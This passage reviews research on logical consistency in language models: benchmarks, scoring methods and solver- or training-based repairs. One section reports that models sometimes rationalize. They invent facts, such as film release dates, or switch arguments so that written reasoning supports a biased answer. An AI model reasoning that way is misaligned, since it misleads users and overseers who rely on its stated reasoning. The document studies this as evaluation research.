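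*Wait, that’s not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond when every option is wrong. The researchers gave models simple addition problems with two wrong answers. In one prompt, they asked "What is 0 + 0?", offered 1 and 4, and instructed the model to "Respond solely with A or B". They either warned the model that the right answer might be missing, gave no hint, or told it to choose an option regardless. The table shows how often models objected or gave the right sum, next to their accuracy when one option was correct.

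| Model | Accuracy with a correct option | Warned | No hint | Told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 94.5% | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base version | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, trained on human preferences | 89.1% | 53% | 16% | 16% |

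Góral and colleagues conclude that training models to be helpful can weaken their critical judgment. But a model that replies "A" to this prompt may not have accepted that 0 + 0 is 1, because the instruction allows only two replies and neither expresses disagreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently tell that both options were wrong, since it almost never objected without a hint but almost always did after a warning. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku also picked an option when the researchers replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", which the models are very unlikely to have mistaken for sums. Scores rose when the researchers dropped the instruction to reply with a letter.

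A high score is ambiguous for the same reason. A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so it may write the right sum only because it doesn't follow the instruction to answer with a letter. But following instructions doesn't explain every result, since Llama 3.1-405B objected more often when told to choose than when given no hint.

People also tend to pick one of the options offered, even when none is right. In the same study, 50 participants answered 27 ordinary questions and 3 with no right option. They spotted 2.02 of the 3 on average, and 14 people spotted none. These figures imply that at most 21 of the 50 missed one or more, although Góral and colleagues write that over 80% struggled.

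To find out what a model believes, an evaluator has to let it reject every listed answer. Wang and colleagues replaced the right option with "none of the above", so their models' failures are better evidence of inconsistency than they would be without that option. This option matters even more for decision models, because their probabilities always sum to 1 over the listed options. A high probability for a wrong answer may mean only that the model rated the others as worse.

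### Lowering accuracy scores for instability

Some researchers combine accuracy and stability in one number. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, propose *consistency-rebalanced accuracy* (CoRA). A program makes altered versions of each question without changing its right answer. It shuffles the options, replaces a wrong option with "none of the above", or pairs the right option with a single wrong one, and it also combines these edits. A five-option question has 26 versions. If *a* is the accuracy on the original questions and *b* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every version, then

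CoRA = *a* × (1 − (*a* − *b*))

On MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, GPT-4o had *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.73, so its score was 0.85 × 0.88, or about 0.75. MedLlama3, a small medical model, had *a* = 0.74 and *b* = 0.18, so its score was 0.74 × 0.44, or about 0.33. The gap between the two models is 11 points in accuracy and about 42 points in score.

The formula can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one, even when both answer the same share of questions correctly in every version. For example, a model that, like MedLlama3, answers 18% of questions correctly in every version but has an accuracy of only 0.60 would score 0.60 × 0.58, or about 0.35, and rank above MedLlama3. Like other set-level scores, the share *b* falls as the number of versions grows. Reporting *a* and *b* separately is clearer, together with the number of versions and the share of questions the model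 answers correctly in all of 26 identical calls.

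## Testing questions linked by implication

An evaluator can also link questions that ask different things. If a model answers "yes" to "Is it a poodle?", it must also answer "yes" to "Is it a dog?" to be consistent. These tests can cover many more facts than variants of a single item can, but the evaluator has to get every link right.

### Writing the links as constraints

A link can be written as a list of the answer pairs it allows. *LogiConBench*, a benchmark published in 2026, uses the three kinds of links in this table.

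| Link | Example of X and Y | Allowed answers to X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| X implies Y | "Is it a poodle?", "Is it a dog?" | yes–yes, no–yes, no–no |
| X and Y are equivalent | "If it rains, does the ground get wet?", "If the ground isn't wet, is it not raining?" | yes–yes, no–no |
| Exactly one is true | "Is Norway larger than Sweden?", "Is Sweden larger than Norway?" | yes–no, no–yes |

The second row contains a statement and its contrapositive. The relation in the third row holds for comparisons only if the two things can't be equal, because if they were equal, "no" would be the right answer to both questions.

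Suppose an evaluator asks whether an animal is a poodle, whether it is a dog and whether it is a mammal. Two links connect these questions, one from "poodle" to "dog" and one from "dog" to "mammal". To find the permitted patterns, the evaluator lists all eight combinations of answers and removes those that break a link.

| Poodle? | Dog? | Mammal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | permitted |
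| no | yes | yes | permitted |
| no | no | yes | permitted |
| no | no | no | permitted |
| yes | yes | no | breaks "dog implies mammal" |
| no | yes | no | breaks "dog implies mammal" |
| yes | no | yes | breaks "poodle implies dog" |
| yes | no | no | breaks "poodle implies dog" |

Random answers pass this test half the time, and a model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" passes every time. Some relations are therefore more informative than others. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) rates the informativeness of each relation it tests, including transitivity, implication, negation and exclusivity.

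A model that gives the same answer to every question will contradict itself on comparisons arranged in a circle. If three towns lie at different latitudes, the answers to "Is A north of B?", "Is B north of C?" and "Is C north of A?" can't all be "yes" or all be "no", while the other six patterns are possible. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, found simple contradictions like these when models compared points on a line or a plane, or reasoned about a family tree. Even the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were not fully consistent.

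A model that answers yes to all three statements in a circle contradicts itself if its answers are assertions, but it can be coherent if they are best guesses. At most two of the statements can be true, so their probabilities can sum to at most 2, which allows each a probability of two thirds. An unsure model can also coherently accept every premise in a long chain and reject the conclusion. If a conclusion follows from six premises and the model gives each premise a probability of 0.9, coherence requires only that the conclusion have a probability of at least 0.4 (6 × 0.9 − 5).

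*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* reports how often seven models affirmed a set of premises in separate questions but denied a conclusion that follows from them. The failure rates ranged from 17% to 58%, depending on the depth and structure of the reasoning. Some of these failures may be coherent best guesses, since each premise can be likely on its own even when the conclusion is unlikely. An evaluator can check for this by asking for probabilities, or avoid the problem by stating the premises as facts in the prompt.

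### What a set has to do to pass

Gu and Chen pass a model on a family of questions only if it answers the base question and all four reformulations correctly, but *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* tests only whether the answers are consistent with each other.

A model that answers "cannot be determined" to every question never contradicts itself, so it passes under the weaker condition while telling the user nothing, as Mohammad and Hasan point out in *Coherence Under Commitment*. The same model fails Gu and Chen's condition on every set that has a definite answer. An evaluator who allows abstention should therefore report how often the model abstained.

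*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduced ConsistencyBench in 2026. It has 1,904 questions in 493 sets, an average of 3.9 per set. The questions cover six categories of formal and everyday reasoning and are linked by relations such as contrapositives and transitive chains. GPT-4.1 did best of the eighteen models tested, answering 83.0% of single questions correctly but passing only 46.7% of sets. Across all the models, the set-level score was 36 to 57 percentage points below single-question accuracy.

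The abstract calls the set-level score "consistency" but doesn't define it, so 46.7% could be the share of sets answered entirely correctly or the share without a contradiction. The first reading would put the score close to what independent errors would produce, while the second would be a much worse result because GPT-4.1's answers would have contradicted each other in more than half of the sets.

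GPT-4.1 gave about 324 wrong answers and failed about 263 sets. Each failed set contains at least one wrong answer, so under either condition, at least three quarters of the failed sets must contain exactly one.

The ranking is also surprising because GPT-4.1 came out ahead of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and o3, even though it doesn't reason at length before answering. In Gu and Chen's test, the reasoning model o4-mini did best, passing 96.9% of families, each of which requires five correct answers out of five. Ambiguous questions or answer-key mistakes in ConsistencyBench could explain part of the difference in scores, because they would lower every model's score. The benchmark was also used to test a repair method called consistency-guided decoding.

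### Recognizing consistent statements

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a set of statements is consistent. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) includes this consistent set of three statements: if a couple walk hand in hand down a street, a couple is walking together; no couple is walking together; and no couple walks hand in hand down a street.

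*LogiConBench* reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast exceed 95% accuracy on this and several other older datasets, so these can no longer distinguish between strong models. It attributes the high scores to the datasets' small size, few distinct rules and mostly short chains of reasoning. The datasets are also hard to extend because people wrote them or adapted them from existing data.

LogiConBench generates its statements automatically instead. A program starts with a simple statement *p* and adds related ones: "not *p*", "*p* and *q*" and "*p* or *q*", where *q* comes from a list of eight simple statements. It expands each new statement in the same way, building a graph whose links mark implications and contradictions between statements. The program then picks two to five statements that lie close together in the graph and finds a short set of links connecting them. It follows these links,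 as in the poodle example, and keeps every combination of "true" and "false" that violates none of them. Finally, templates turn the symbols into English sentences.

Models face two main tasks. In the checking task, they get one combination and decide whether it is contradictory. In the listing task, they give all the consistent combinations, and an answer is correct only if the list is complete and contains nothing else. For the three poodle questions, the correct list would be the four permitted rows. The table shows results when the prompt included three worked examples with their reasoning.

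| Model | Checking, 2 statements | Checking, 5 statements | Listing, 2 statements | Listing, 5 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 90% | 41% | 16% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96% | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 12% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 75% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 68% | 5% | 0% |

GPT-5 scored highest of the fourteen models on the listing task, averaging 34%. It averaged 58% on items whose statements were joined by short chains of links.

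Part of the gap between the tasks comes from their size. Five statements have 32 true/false combinations, and one mistake makes the whole list wrong. Oddly, though, GPT-5 listed the consistent combinations correctly less than half the time even for two statements, which have only four combinations.

The answer key may be partly to blame. The program follows only the links on its chosen path, so it can miss other connections between the statements. For example, if "the lamp is red and the door is open" is true, then "the lamp isn't red or the door is open" must also be true, because the door is open. But the path between them runs through "the lamp is red" and "the lamp isn't red" and doesn't include the door, so the program would accept the first statement as true and the second as false. Such overlaps should be fairly common, because there are only eight simple statements to draw from. GPT-5's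 93% on the checking task suggests that most of the key is right, but a listing item is spoiled if the key is wrong about any of its combinations.

Some of the published figures also conflict. Grok 4 Fast's lists for two statements were reportedly exactly right in 20% of cases, but only 13% of its replies were in a usable format. The benchmark suggests that exhaustive listing is hard, but it is less reliable as a measure of the difficulty.

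Even with a perfect answer key, neither task would measure how often a model contradicts itself. The statements are made from random words, so the model has no beliefs about them, and it sees them all in one prompt. A model could reliably spot contradictions within a prompt and still give conflicting answers in separate calls, where it isn't asked to compare them.

### Asking a comparison both ways round

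Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions between answers that models gave in separate calls. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" about the length of books, the location of towns, the dates of films and similar facts. Exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes". They asked each model every question ten times and required it to reason step by step before answering.

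The researchers wanted to find systematic contradictions, so they flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, for example 10 right answers out of 10 on one and at most 5 out of 10 on the other.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points across all questions of that type, such as those asking which book is longer.
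- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

The flagged share therefore doesn't measure how often a model contradicts itself. A model that answered one question correctly 9 times out of 10 and its reverse 6 times out of 10 would often contradict itself without being flagged.

The table gives the flagged share for nine of the sixteen model versions. The other columns show how often another model found each of three patterns in the written reasoning of the flagged pairs. A pair can show more than one pattern.

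| Model | Flagged pairs | Changed facts | Switched arguments | Flipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51% | 78% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67% | 45% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76% | 28% | 46% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99% | 19% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 36% | 76% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14% | 8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% | 100% | 15% | 8% |
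| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A pair of questions about two Indian films illustrates *changed facts*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking answered "yes" all 25 times when asked whether *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and 23 of 25 times when asked the reverse. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but its "yes" replies dated *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 for the first question and after 1999 for the second. When asked only for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, it gave years ranging from 1987 to 2013. The model lacked the date and supplied one that made the answer "yes".

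*Switched arguments* means that the model applied a different standard to each question. For example, when asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their latitudes and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered "no" again, arguing that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents.

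In a *flipped answer*, the reasoning is the same both times but the final "yes" or "no" doesn't match it. For example, when asked whether one Syrian place was south of another, Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that it was and then answered "no".

Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as rationalization, in which a bias towards "yes" or "no" determines the answer and the model then writes reasoning to support it. The film example fits this well, because independent guesses at an unknown date wouldn't depend on the order of the question. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also partly predict the bias for each type of question from the model's internal state before it began to reason. They acknowledge that they haven't established the cause, and that different wording might instead lead a model to recall different facts.

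Rationalization explains flipped answers less well, because the reasoning in those cases supports the opposite answer. Arcuschin and colleagues describe flips as less prevalent, but they report them in 94% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's flagged pairs and over half of those from three other models in the table. The model that classified these patterns was only moderately reliable, so the percentages are rough.

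Ambiguity was a problem even with such simple questions. Early versions of the test flagged 3.2–19.6% of pairs, and five rounds of removing ambiguous questions lowered this to 0.04–13.5%. In a final check, one of the researchers still judged about 2% of pairs ambiguous. The best models had less than 2% of their pairs flagged, so their remaining contradictions could come largely from ambiguous questions. Chance explains only a small part of the rest. When eight of the better models were given 100 replies per question instead of 10, an average of 76% of their flagged pairs still met the conditions for being flagged.

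Abstention also affects the ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's flagged share was 0.04% with a short thinking budget and 0.25% with a long one. At least one of the ten replies gave no clear "yes" or "no" on 27% of questions with the short budget, compared with 6.5% with the long one. Extra thinking led the model to answer some questions it knew too little about. The test deliberately uses obscure people, places and works, so these contradictions should be rarer on familiar facts.

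### Which relations strong models still break

Strong models' answers now satisfy most single-step logical relations, at least when the models reason first. The models do worse on stacked negations when they don't reason first, on some questions about "all" and "some" when they do, and on related probabilities.

Gu and Chen's results for GPT-5.4 vary considerably with the setting. The table gives the share of families in which the model answered all five questions correctly. Each row covers 50 families.

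| Type of question | No reasoning | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| "Not both" rewritten as "not one or not the other", and similar | 100% | 100% |
| Inference in several steps | 100% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| Simple "if… then" reasoning | 86% | 100% |
| Invalid inferences from "if… then" | 84% | 98% |
| Stacked negations | 50% | 94% |
| "All" and "some" | 92% | 20% |

The fall in the last row comes from "cannot be determined" answers rather than from more contradictions of the usual kind. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 gave this answer to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", and the key counts it as wrong each time. In 24 of the 50 families, it gave this answer to the base question. If some questions require "all A are B" to imply "some A are B", the answer is defensible, because modern logic doesn't allow that step unless at least one A exists. An evaluator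 should state that at least one A exists before counting the answer as an error.

GPT-5.4-mini's 72.4% on contrapositives may also mix two difficulties, because Gu and Chen use the label for different kinds of rewording. Some items replace a conditional, such as "if it is raining, the ground is wet", with its contrapositive. Another rewords "Is it true that cats are mammals?" as "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?", which is not a contrapositive.

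In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, written reasoning reduced contradictions in deductive questions but increased them in abductive ones, which ask for the most likely explanation. The four models tested also contradicted themselves about twice as often when the configuration changed between related questions, so evaluators should keep the configuration fixed.

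*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) compared three relations between probabilities. The simplest is that the probabilities of success and failure must sum to 100%. Across 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, GPT-5.4's estimates summed to 110% on average and Claude Opus 4.6's to 95%. When the scenario stated the probability, no model had any such bias.

The *conjunction* check requires "A and B" to be no more probable than A alone. The table gives five models' English results for this check and for *dose-response* questions, which present a scenario in four versions. The evidence for an outcome gets stronger or weaker with each version, and the estimate should rise or fall with it. A reversal is a step between consecutive versions where the estimate moves the wrong way.

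| Model | Conjunction violations | Dose-response reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |

The conjunction results are encouraging, but they come from only ten sets of questions, so the difference between 0% and 10% may be one or two answers.

Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training has made models coherent in a single step but not consistent when they update over a series of steps. That may be right, but the two checks aren't equally strict. The conjunction rule holds for any A and B, but probability theory doesn't guarantee that a student who has done more practice questions is more likely to pass, since the student might be practicing more because the course is going badly.

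The rates are also suspiciously similar. Five models from three companies all reversed between 28% and 33% of the steps, and each series has three steps. If about one step in three didn't clearly strengthen or weaken the evidence, every model would score in this range without being incoherent. Random variation could add reversals where two neighboring versions have about equally strong evidence. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator could first have people rank the four versions, keep only the series they agree on, and repeat each question often enough to measure the random variation.

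## Repairing inconsistent answers

Researchers have tried to remove contradictions after a model has answered, while it is answering, and during training. The first approach leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate program, a *solver*, to choose a set of answers that don't contradict each other.

### Choosing among a model's answers

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, described an early method of this kind, called ConCoRD. Its predecessor BeliefBank also used a solver but, as Cheng and colleagues note, it needed people to supply the logical links. ConCoRD estimates the links automatically, in four steps:

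1. The model proposes one or more answers to each question, with a probability for each.
2. A small language model turns each answer into a statement, such as "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia".
3. A *natural language inference* (NLI) model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares the statements in pairs.
4. A solver picks one answer per question.

The solver looks for the combination of answers with the highest score. The score is the product of the answers' odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplied by 1 − *r* for each link the combination violates, where *r* is the NLI model's confidence in that link.

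In Mitchell and colleagues' example, a model's most probable answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose it gives Tbilisi 0.6 and Kabul 0.4 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.9 and Atlanta 0.1 for Georgia. The NLI model assigns a 95% probability that the two Tbilisi answers contradict each other.

| Afghanistan | Georgia | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 9 × 0.05 = 0.68 |
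| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 9 = 6.0 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 1.5 × 0.11 = 0.17 |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.67 × 0.11 = 0.07 |

Because the model assigned lower confidence to the first answer than to the second, the solver changes the first to Kabul. Two settings control how readily it makes such changes. One sets how much the model's confidence counts relative to the links, and the other discards links to which the NLI model assigns low confidence. Mitchell and colleagues tuned both on questions with known answers.

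ConCoRD was tested on yes/no questions about 85 subjects, such as whether a lion can drink liquids. Consistency was measured as the share of known implications that the answers satisfied, counting only those whose premise the model had affirmed. For the smaller of two versions of Macaw, ConCoRD raised consistency from 0.835 to 0.920 and F1 from 0.831 to 0.914. When the solver used the dataset's list of implications instead of the NLI model's links, consistency was higher, at 0.934, but F1 was lower, at 0.862. The NLI model's links may include useful ones that the list lacks.

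ConCoRD needs no retraining, but the number of pairs it must compare grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for 100 answers. Comparing pairs can also miss a contradiction among three or more answers, such as answering "no" to each of the guitar's three possible positions. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) shows that checking pairs can never guarantee that a whole set is consistent, and that the number of checks needed can grow exponentially with the size of the set. It proposes a method that repeatedly divides the set to find the smallest groups of conflicting statements.

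### Combining atomic answers by integer programming

Compound options make the solver's task easier because the links are written in the options. Junias and Pacheco use these links in a method that never shows the model a compound option. For each atomic answer, the model chooses between two statements, one that the answer fits the question and one that it doesn't. The probability of the first statement is the answer's score, *s*.

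An *integer linear program*, an optimization problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, then combines the scores. Here every unknown is 0 or 1. For an atomic answer, *y* = 1 means that it is true, and for a compound option, *x* = 1 means that it is right. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ belong to the two atomic answers in an option, these constraints reproduce the truth table:

| Operator | Constraints |
|---|---|
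| "and" | *x* ≤ *y*₁, *x* ≤ *y*₂, *x* ≥ *y*₁ + *y*₂ − 1 |
| "or" | *x* ≥ *y*₁, *x* ≥ *y*₂, *x* ≤ *y*₁ + *y*₂ |
| "neither/nor" | *x* ≤ 1 − *y*₁, *x* ≤ 1 − *y*₂, *x* ≥ 1 − *y*₁ − *y*₂ |

For example, if both answers in a "neither/nor" option are false, the last constraint becomes *x* ≥ 1, so the option must be right. Another constraint makes the values of *x* sum to 1, because each item has exactly one right option. Among the assignments that satisfy all the constraints, the solver picks the one with the highest total, where each accepted atomic answer adds *s* and each rejected one adds 1 − *s*.

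One of Junias and Pacheco's examples asks what you would use to write on a whiteboard. Suppose the options are "a marker and chalk" and "a marker and a dry-erase pen", and the model's scores are 0.95 for the marker, 0.90 for the pen and 0.60 for chalk. If the marker is false, both options are wrong, which the constraints don't allow. That leaves four assignments:

| Pen | Chalk | "marker and chalk" | "marker and pen" | Total | Allowed? |
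|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | right | right | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60 = 2.45 | no |
| true | false | wrong | right | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 2.25 | yes |
| false | true | right | wrong | 0.95 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 1.65 | yes |
| false | false | wrong | wrong | 0.95 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 1.45 | no |

The solver picks the second row and so the right option. To do this, it overrules the model's judgment that chalk would work.

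Junias and Pacheco tested the method on LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA and on a new benchmark, LOGICAL-SATA. They built LOGICAL-SATA's 5,400 items from SATA-BENCH by joining right and wrong answers about a text into compound options. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B's macro-F1 with the method and without it, when the model reasons and then chooses directly among the compound options.

| Operator | LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA, direct | LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA, solver | LOGICAL-SATA, direct | LOGICAL-SATA, solver |
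|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 70.1 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| "or" | 62.3 | 84.0 | 65.2 | 82.2 |
| "neither/nor" | 13.9 | 76.8 | 14.5 | 73.4 |
| mixed | 46.1 | 75.2 | 39.2 | 72.1 |
| all | 48.3 | 77.0 | 47.6 | 75.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking about atomic answers separately. On LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA, applying the truth tables to the resulting judgments, without the solver, raises the score from 48.3 to 72.2. The solver adds 3.6 points, mostly on "or" items, because the separate judgments leave either no right option or several in 57.6% of items. Adjusting the scores using labeled training items adds the last 1.2 points.

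The main tests use a small model, but four others with 1 to 70 billion parameters also improved, by 18 to 35 points overall. However, the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 84.3 to 78.3 on the "and" items in LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA, so a model that already handles an operator well can lose accuracy. The "neither/nor" score of 76.8 is about as high as that benchmark can meaningfully measure, because its answer key contains errors.

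The method makes 5.6 calls per question on average instead of one. Its main form also requires token probabilities, which many providers don't disclose.

### Correcting contradictions while the model answers

Other methods check for conflicts as the model answers and revise the answers before returning them. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduced ConsistencyBench and *consistency-guided decoding*, which uses NLI to find and repair contradictions between answers to related questions. The method requires no training. Across 17 models, it raised the set-level score by an average of 6.6 percentage points and single-question accuracy by an average of 2.8. GPT-4o's set-level score rose the most, by 19.7 points.

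On ConsistencyBench, these averages correspond to about 53 more right answers and 33 more passed sets per model, so the repairs corrected more answers than they made wrong. But even the best model failed more than half of the sets before the repair, so an average gain of this size leaves most failures in place.

A logic solver can make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. The method in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* records what each answer commits the model to, checks whether all the commitments can be true together, and makes the smallest repair that removes a conflict. This raised set consistency from 0.56 to 0.94 on the paper's 390 bundles of questions, while accuracy on single questions stayed about the same. The repairs must therefore have made about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, or replaced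 wrong answers with other wrong ones.

*LogicVault* leaves the repair to the language model. It translates each answer into formal logic and checks it against all earlier answers. If they conflict, it gives the model the smallest group of statements that can't all be true and prompts it to make a correction. A separate component handles cases where the facts have changed, so that an updated answer doesn't count as a contradiction.

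Checking answers one after another makes their order matter. If the first answer is wrong and the model treats it as settled, a later correct answer that conflicts with it will look like the mistake. An evaluator can test for this by asking the same questions in several orders and comparing the repaired answers.

### Training on regrouped questions

Noh and colleagues change the model itself, so that it needs no solver when it answers. Their method, CORE, trains a decision model on different forms of the same item and gives all the forms one shared target. For the original options, the target is

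*q* = 0.3 × *h* + 0.7 × *P*₀

*P*₀ is the model's answer before training, averaged over two orders of the options. *h* is a slightly softened answer key that spreads 5% of the probability equally over all the options and gives the other 95% to the right one.

Suppose the untrained model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, and C is right. Then *h* gives C about 0.967 and the others about 0.017 each, so the targets are:

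- A: 0.3 × 0.017 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.285
- B: 0.3 × 0.017 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.180
- C: 0.3 × 0.967 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.535

If the item merges A and B, the target for "A or B" is 0.285 + 0.180 = 0.465, and the target for C stays at 0.535. A model that matches these targets satisfies additivity exactly.

The targets are only approximately coherent when an option is dropped. CORE rescales *h* and *P*₀ separately before mixing them, so dropping B gives A a target of 0.38. Rescaling the mixed target, as IIA requires, would give 0.35.

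In each training step, the model gets four items, each in four forms, two with the original options and two with regrouped options. It samples 16 answers to each form, and each answer gets a reward of log *q* − log *p*, where *q* is the answer's target probability and *p* is the probability the model gave it. Answers that the model underrates compared with the target get higher rewards than those it overrates, and the average reward is highest when the two distributions match. Subtracting log *p* is essential. In pilot runs with log *q* alone, the model gave merged options without the right answer about four to five times the sum of their members' probabilities. Training directly on the target distribution, without sampling, worked equally well.

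Training d3-lite took 42 minutes on one consumer graphics card and added no overhead to later calls. The table compares CORE with other methods on original and regrouped questions (second column) and on the original questions alone (third column).

| Method | Partition violation | Accuracy, all forms | Accuracy, original items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14.8 | 60.8% | 59.6% |
| One yes/no question per option, no training | 11.6 | 61.3% | 59.5% |
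| Ordinary fine-tuning on the original items | 19.3 | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all forms | 10.4 | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| CORE | 5.8 | 67.1% | 64.6% |
| CORE without the answer key | 5.5 | 64.3% | 61.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but less consistent. It raised the average probability of the model's top answer from 64% to 86%, but did so for each question separately, so a merged option that the model didn't choose got almost no probability. CORE left the average at 64%, so it didn't reduce violations just by making the model less confident.

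However, CORE's consistency came with lower accuracy on the original items, where it scored 2.5 points below ordinary fine-tuning and 3.1 points below fine-tuning on all forms. The near tie in accuracy over all forms hides this difference.

The version without the answer key tests more directly whether consistency improves accuracy. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points across all question forms but by only 1.5 points on the original questions. Most of the gain therefore came from extending the model's correct answers on the original questions to the regrouped ones.

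CORE also lowered the violation on the four larger d3 models, to between 4.1 and 5.7 points. The repair carried over to unfamiliar wordings such as "one of" (a violation of 6.6 points on d3-lite) but less well to a slash (11.7 points). When Noh and colleagues trained d3-lite on a different dataset of everyday questions, the violation on the original benchmarks still fell to 8.3 points, but accuracy rose only to 62.2%. The larger accuracy gain therefore depended on training with items from the same benchmarks as the test.

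Some individual answers got worse after training. On one question about a chart, the model was coherent before training, but afterward it gave the merged option "1.0 or 0.002" a probability of 0.72, although the two options totaled only 0.16 when listed separately in the original question. It answered the original question correctly but the merged version incorrectly.

### Retraining judges and rewriting their rules

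Liao and colleagues used a similar idea to make a judge model's verdict on a whole set of rules agree with its verdicts on the separate rules. Before training, they had Gemma-4-31B judge each rule alone, twice. During training, a verdict on the whole set earned a reward equal to the probability that it matched the verdict implied by those separate judgments. For example, if the model had judged that a reply broke one rule in one of the two judgments for that rule, and had found no other violations, "yes" and "no" would each earn 0.5.

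After training, inconsistency on new exchanges fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on single rules, so most of the change was in the intended direction. Its reasoning about the whole set also grew from an average of 1,600 tokens to 2,200.

The study has no answer key, so nobody knows whether the new verdicts are more accurate. The separate verdicts may be less reliable than the verdict on the whole set, because even rare false alarms add up over 57 rules. A judge trained to agree with the separate verdicts would learn to repeat their false alarms. Liao and colleagues say that it would be equally valid to train the judge to make its separate verdicts match its verdict on the whole set, and that developers should choose explicitly between the two.

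A repair that takes less compute is to make the judge write a verdict on each rule before judging the whole set. This reduced inconsistency for three of the six judges but increased it for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite the rules to make them less ambiguous, without changing the judge. With the two best rewritten versions, 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges went from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% went from consistent to inconsistent. Both versions added rules that rank the others and create exceptions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing what counts as a violation, so people need to check that the rewritten rules still mean what the original writers intended.

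### What a solver can hide

A solver makes the final answers consistent without changing the model. Noh and colleagues illustrate this with a program that reads the text of a merged option to find its members, asks the model only the original question and adds up the members' probabilities. Averaged over three orders of the options, this reduces d3-lite's partition violation to exactly zero and raises accuracy from 60.8% to 63.6%. They don't compare that zero with CORE's 5.8, because the zero describes "the procedure rather than the model". When asked the merged guitar question directly, d3-lite still gives "upper left or bottom right" a probability of 0.31.

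If software has a record of which options it merged, adding their probabilities is simpler than retraining the model and may be enough. This repair fails when the program can't identify the options that were merged. A version written for "X or Y" recognized none of the merged options in four other wordings, and an option such as "left half" doesn't list the options it combines.

A solver can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the capitals example, it kept the answer the model was more confident in. If the model had instead given Tbilisi a confidence of 0.9 for Afghanistan and 0.6 for Georgia, with Atlanta at 0.4 for Georgia, the solver would have kept the wrong answer for Afghanistan and changed the right answer for Georgia to Atlanta. The two answers would then be consistent, but both would be wrong.

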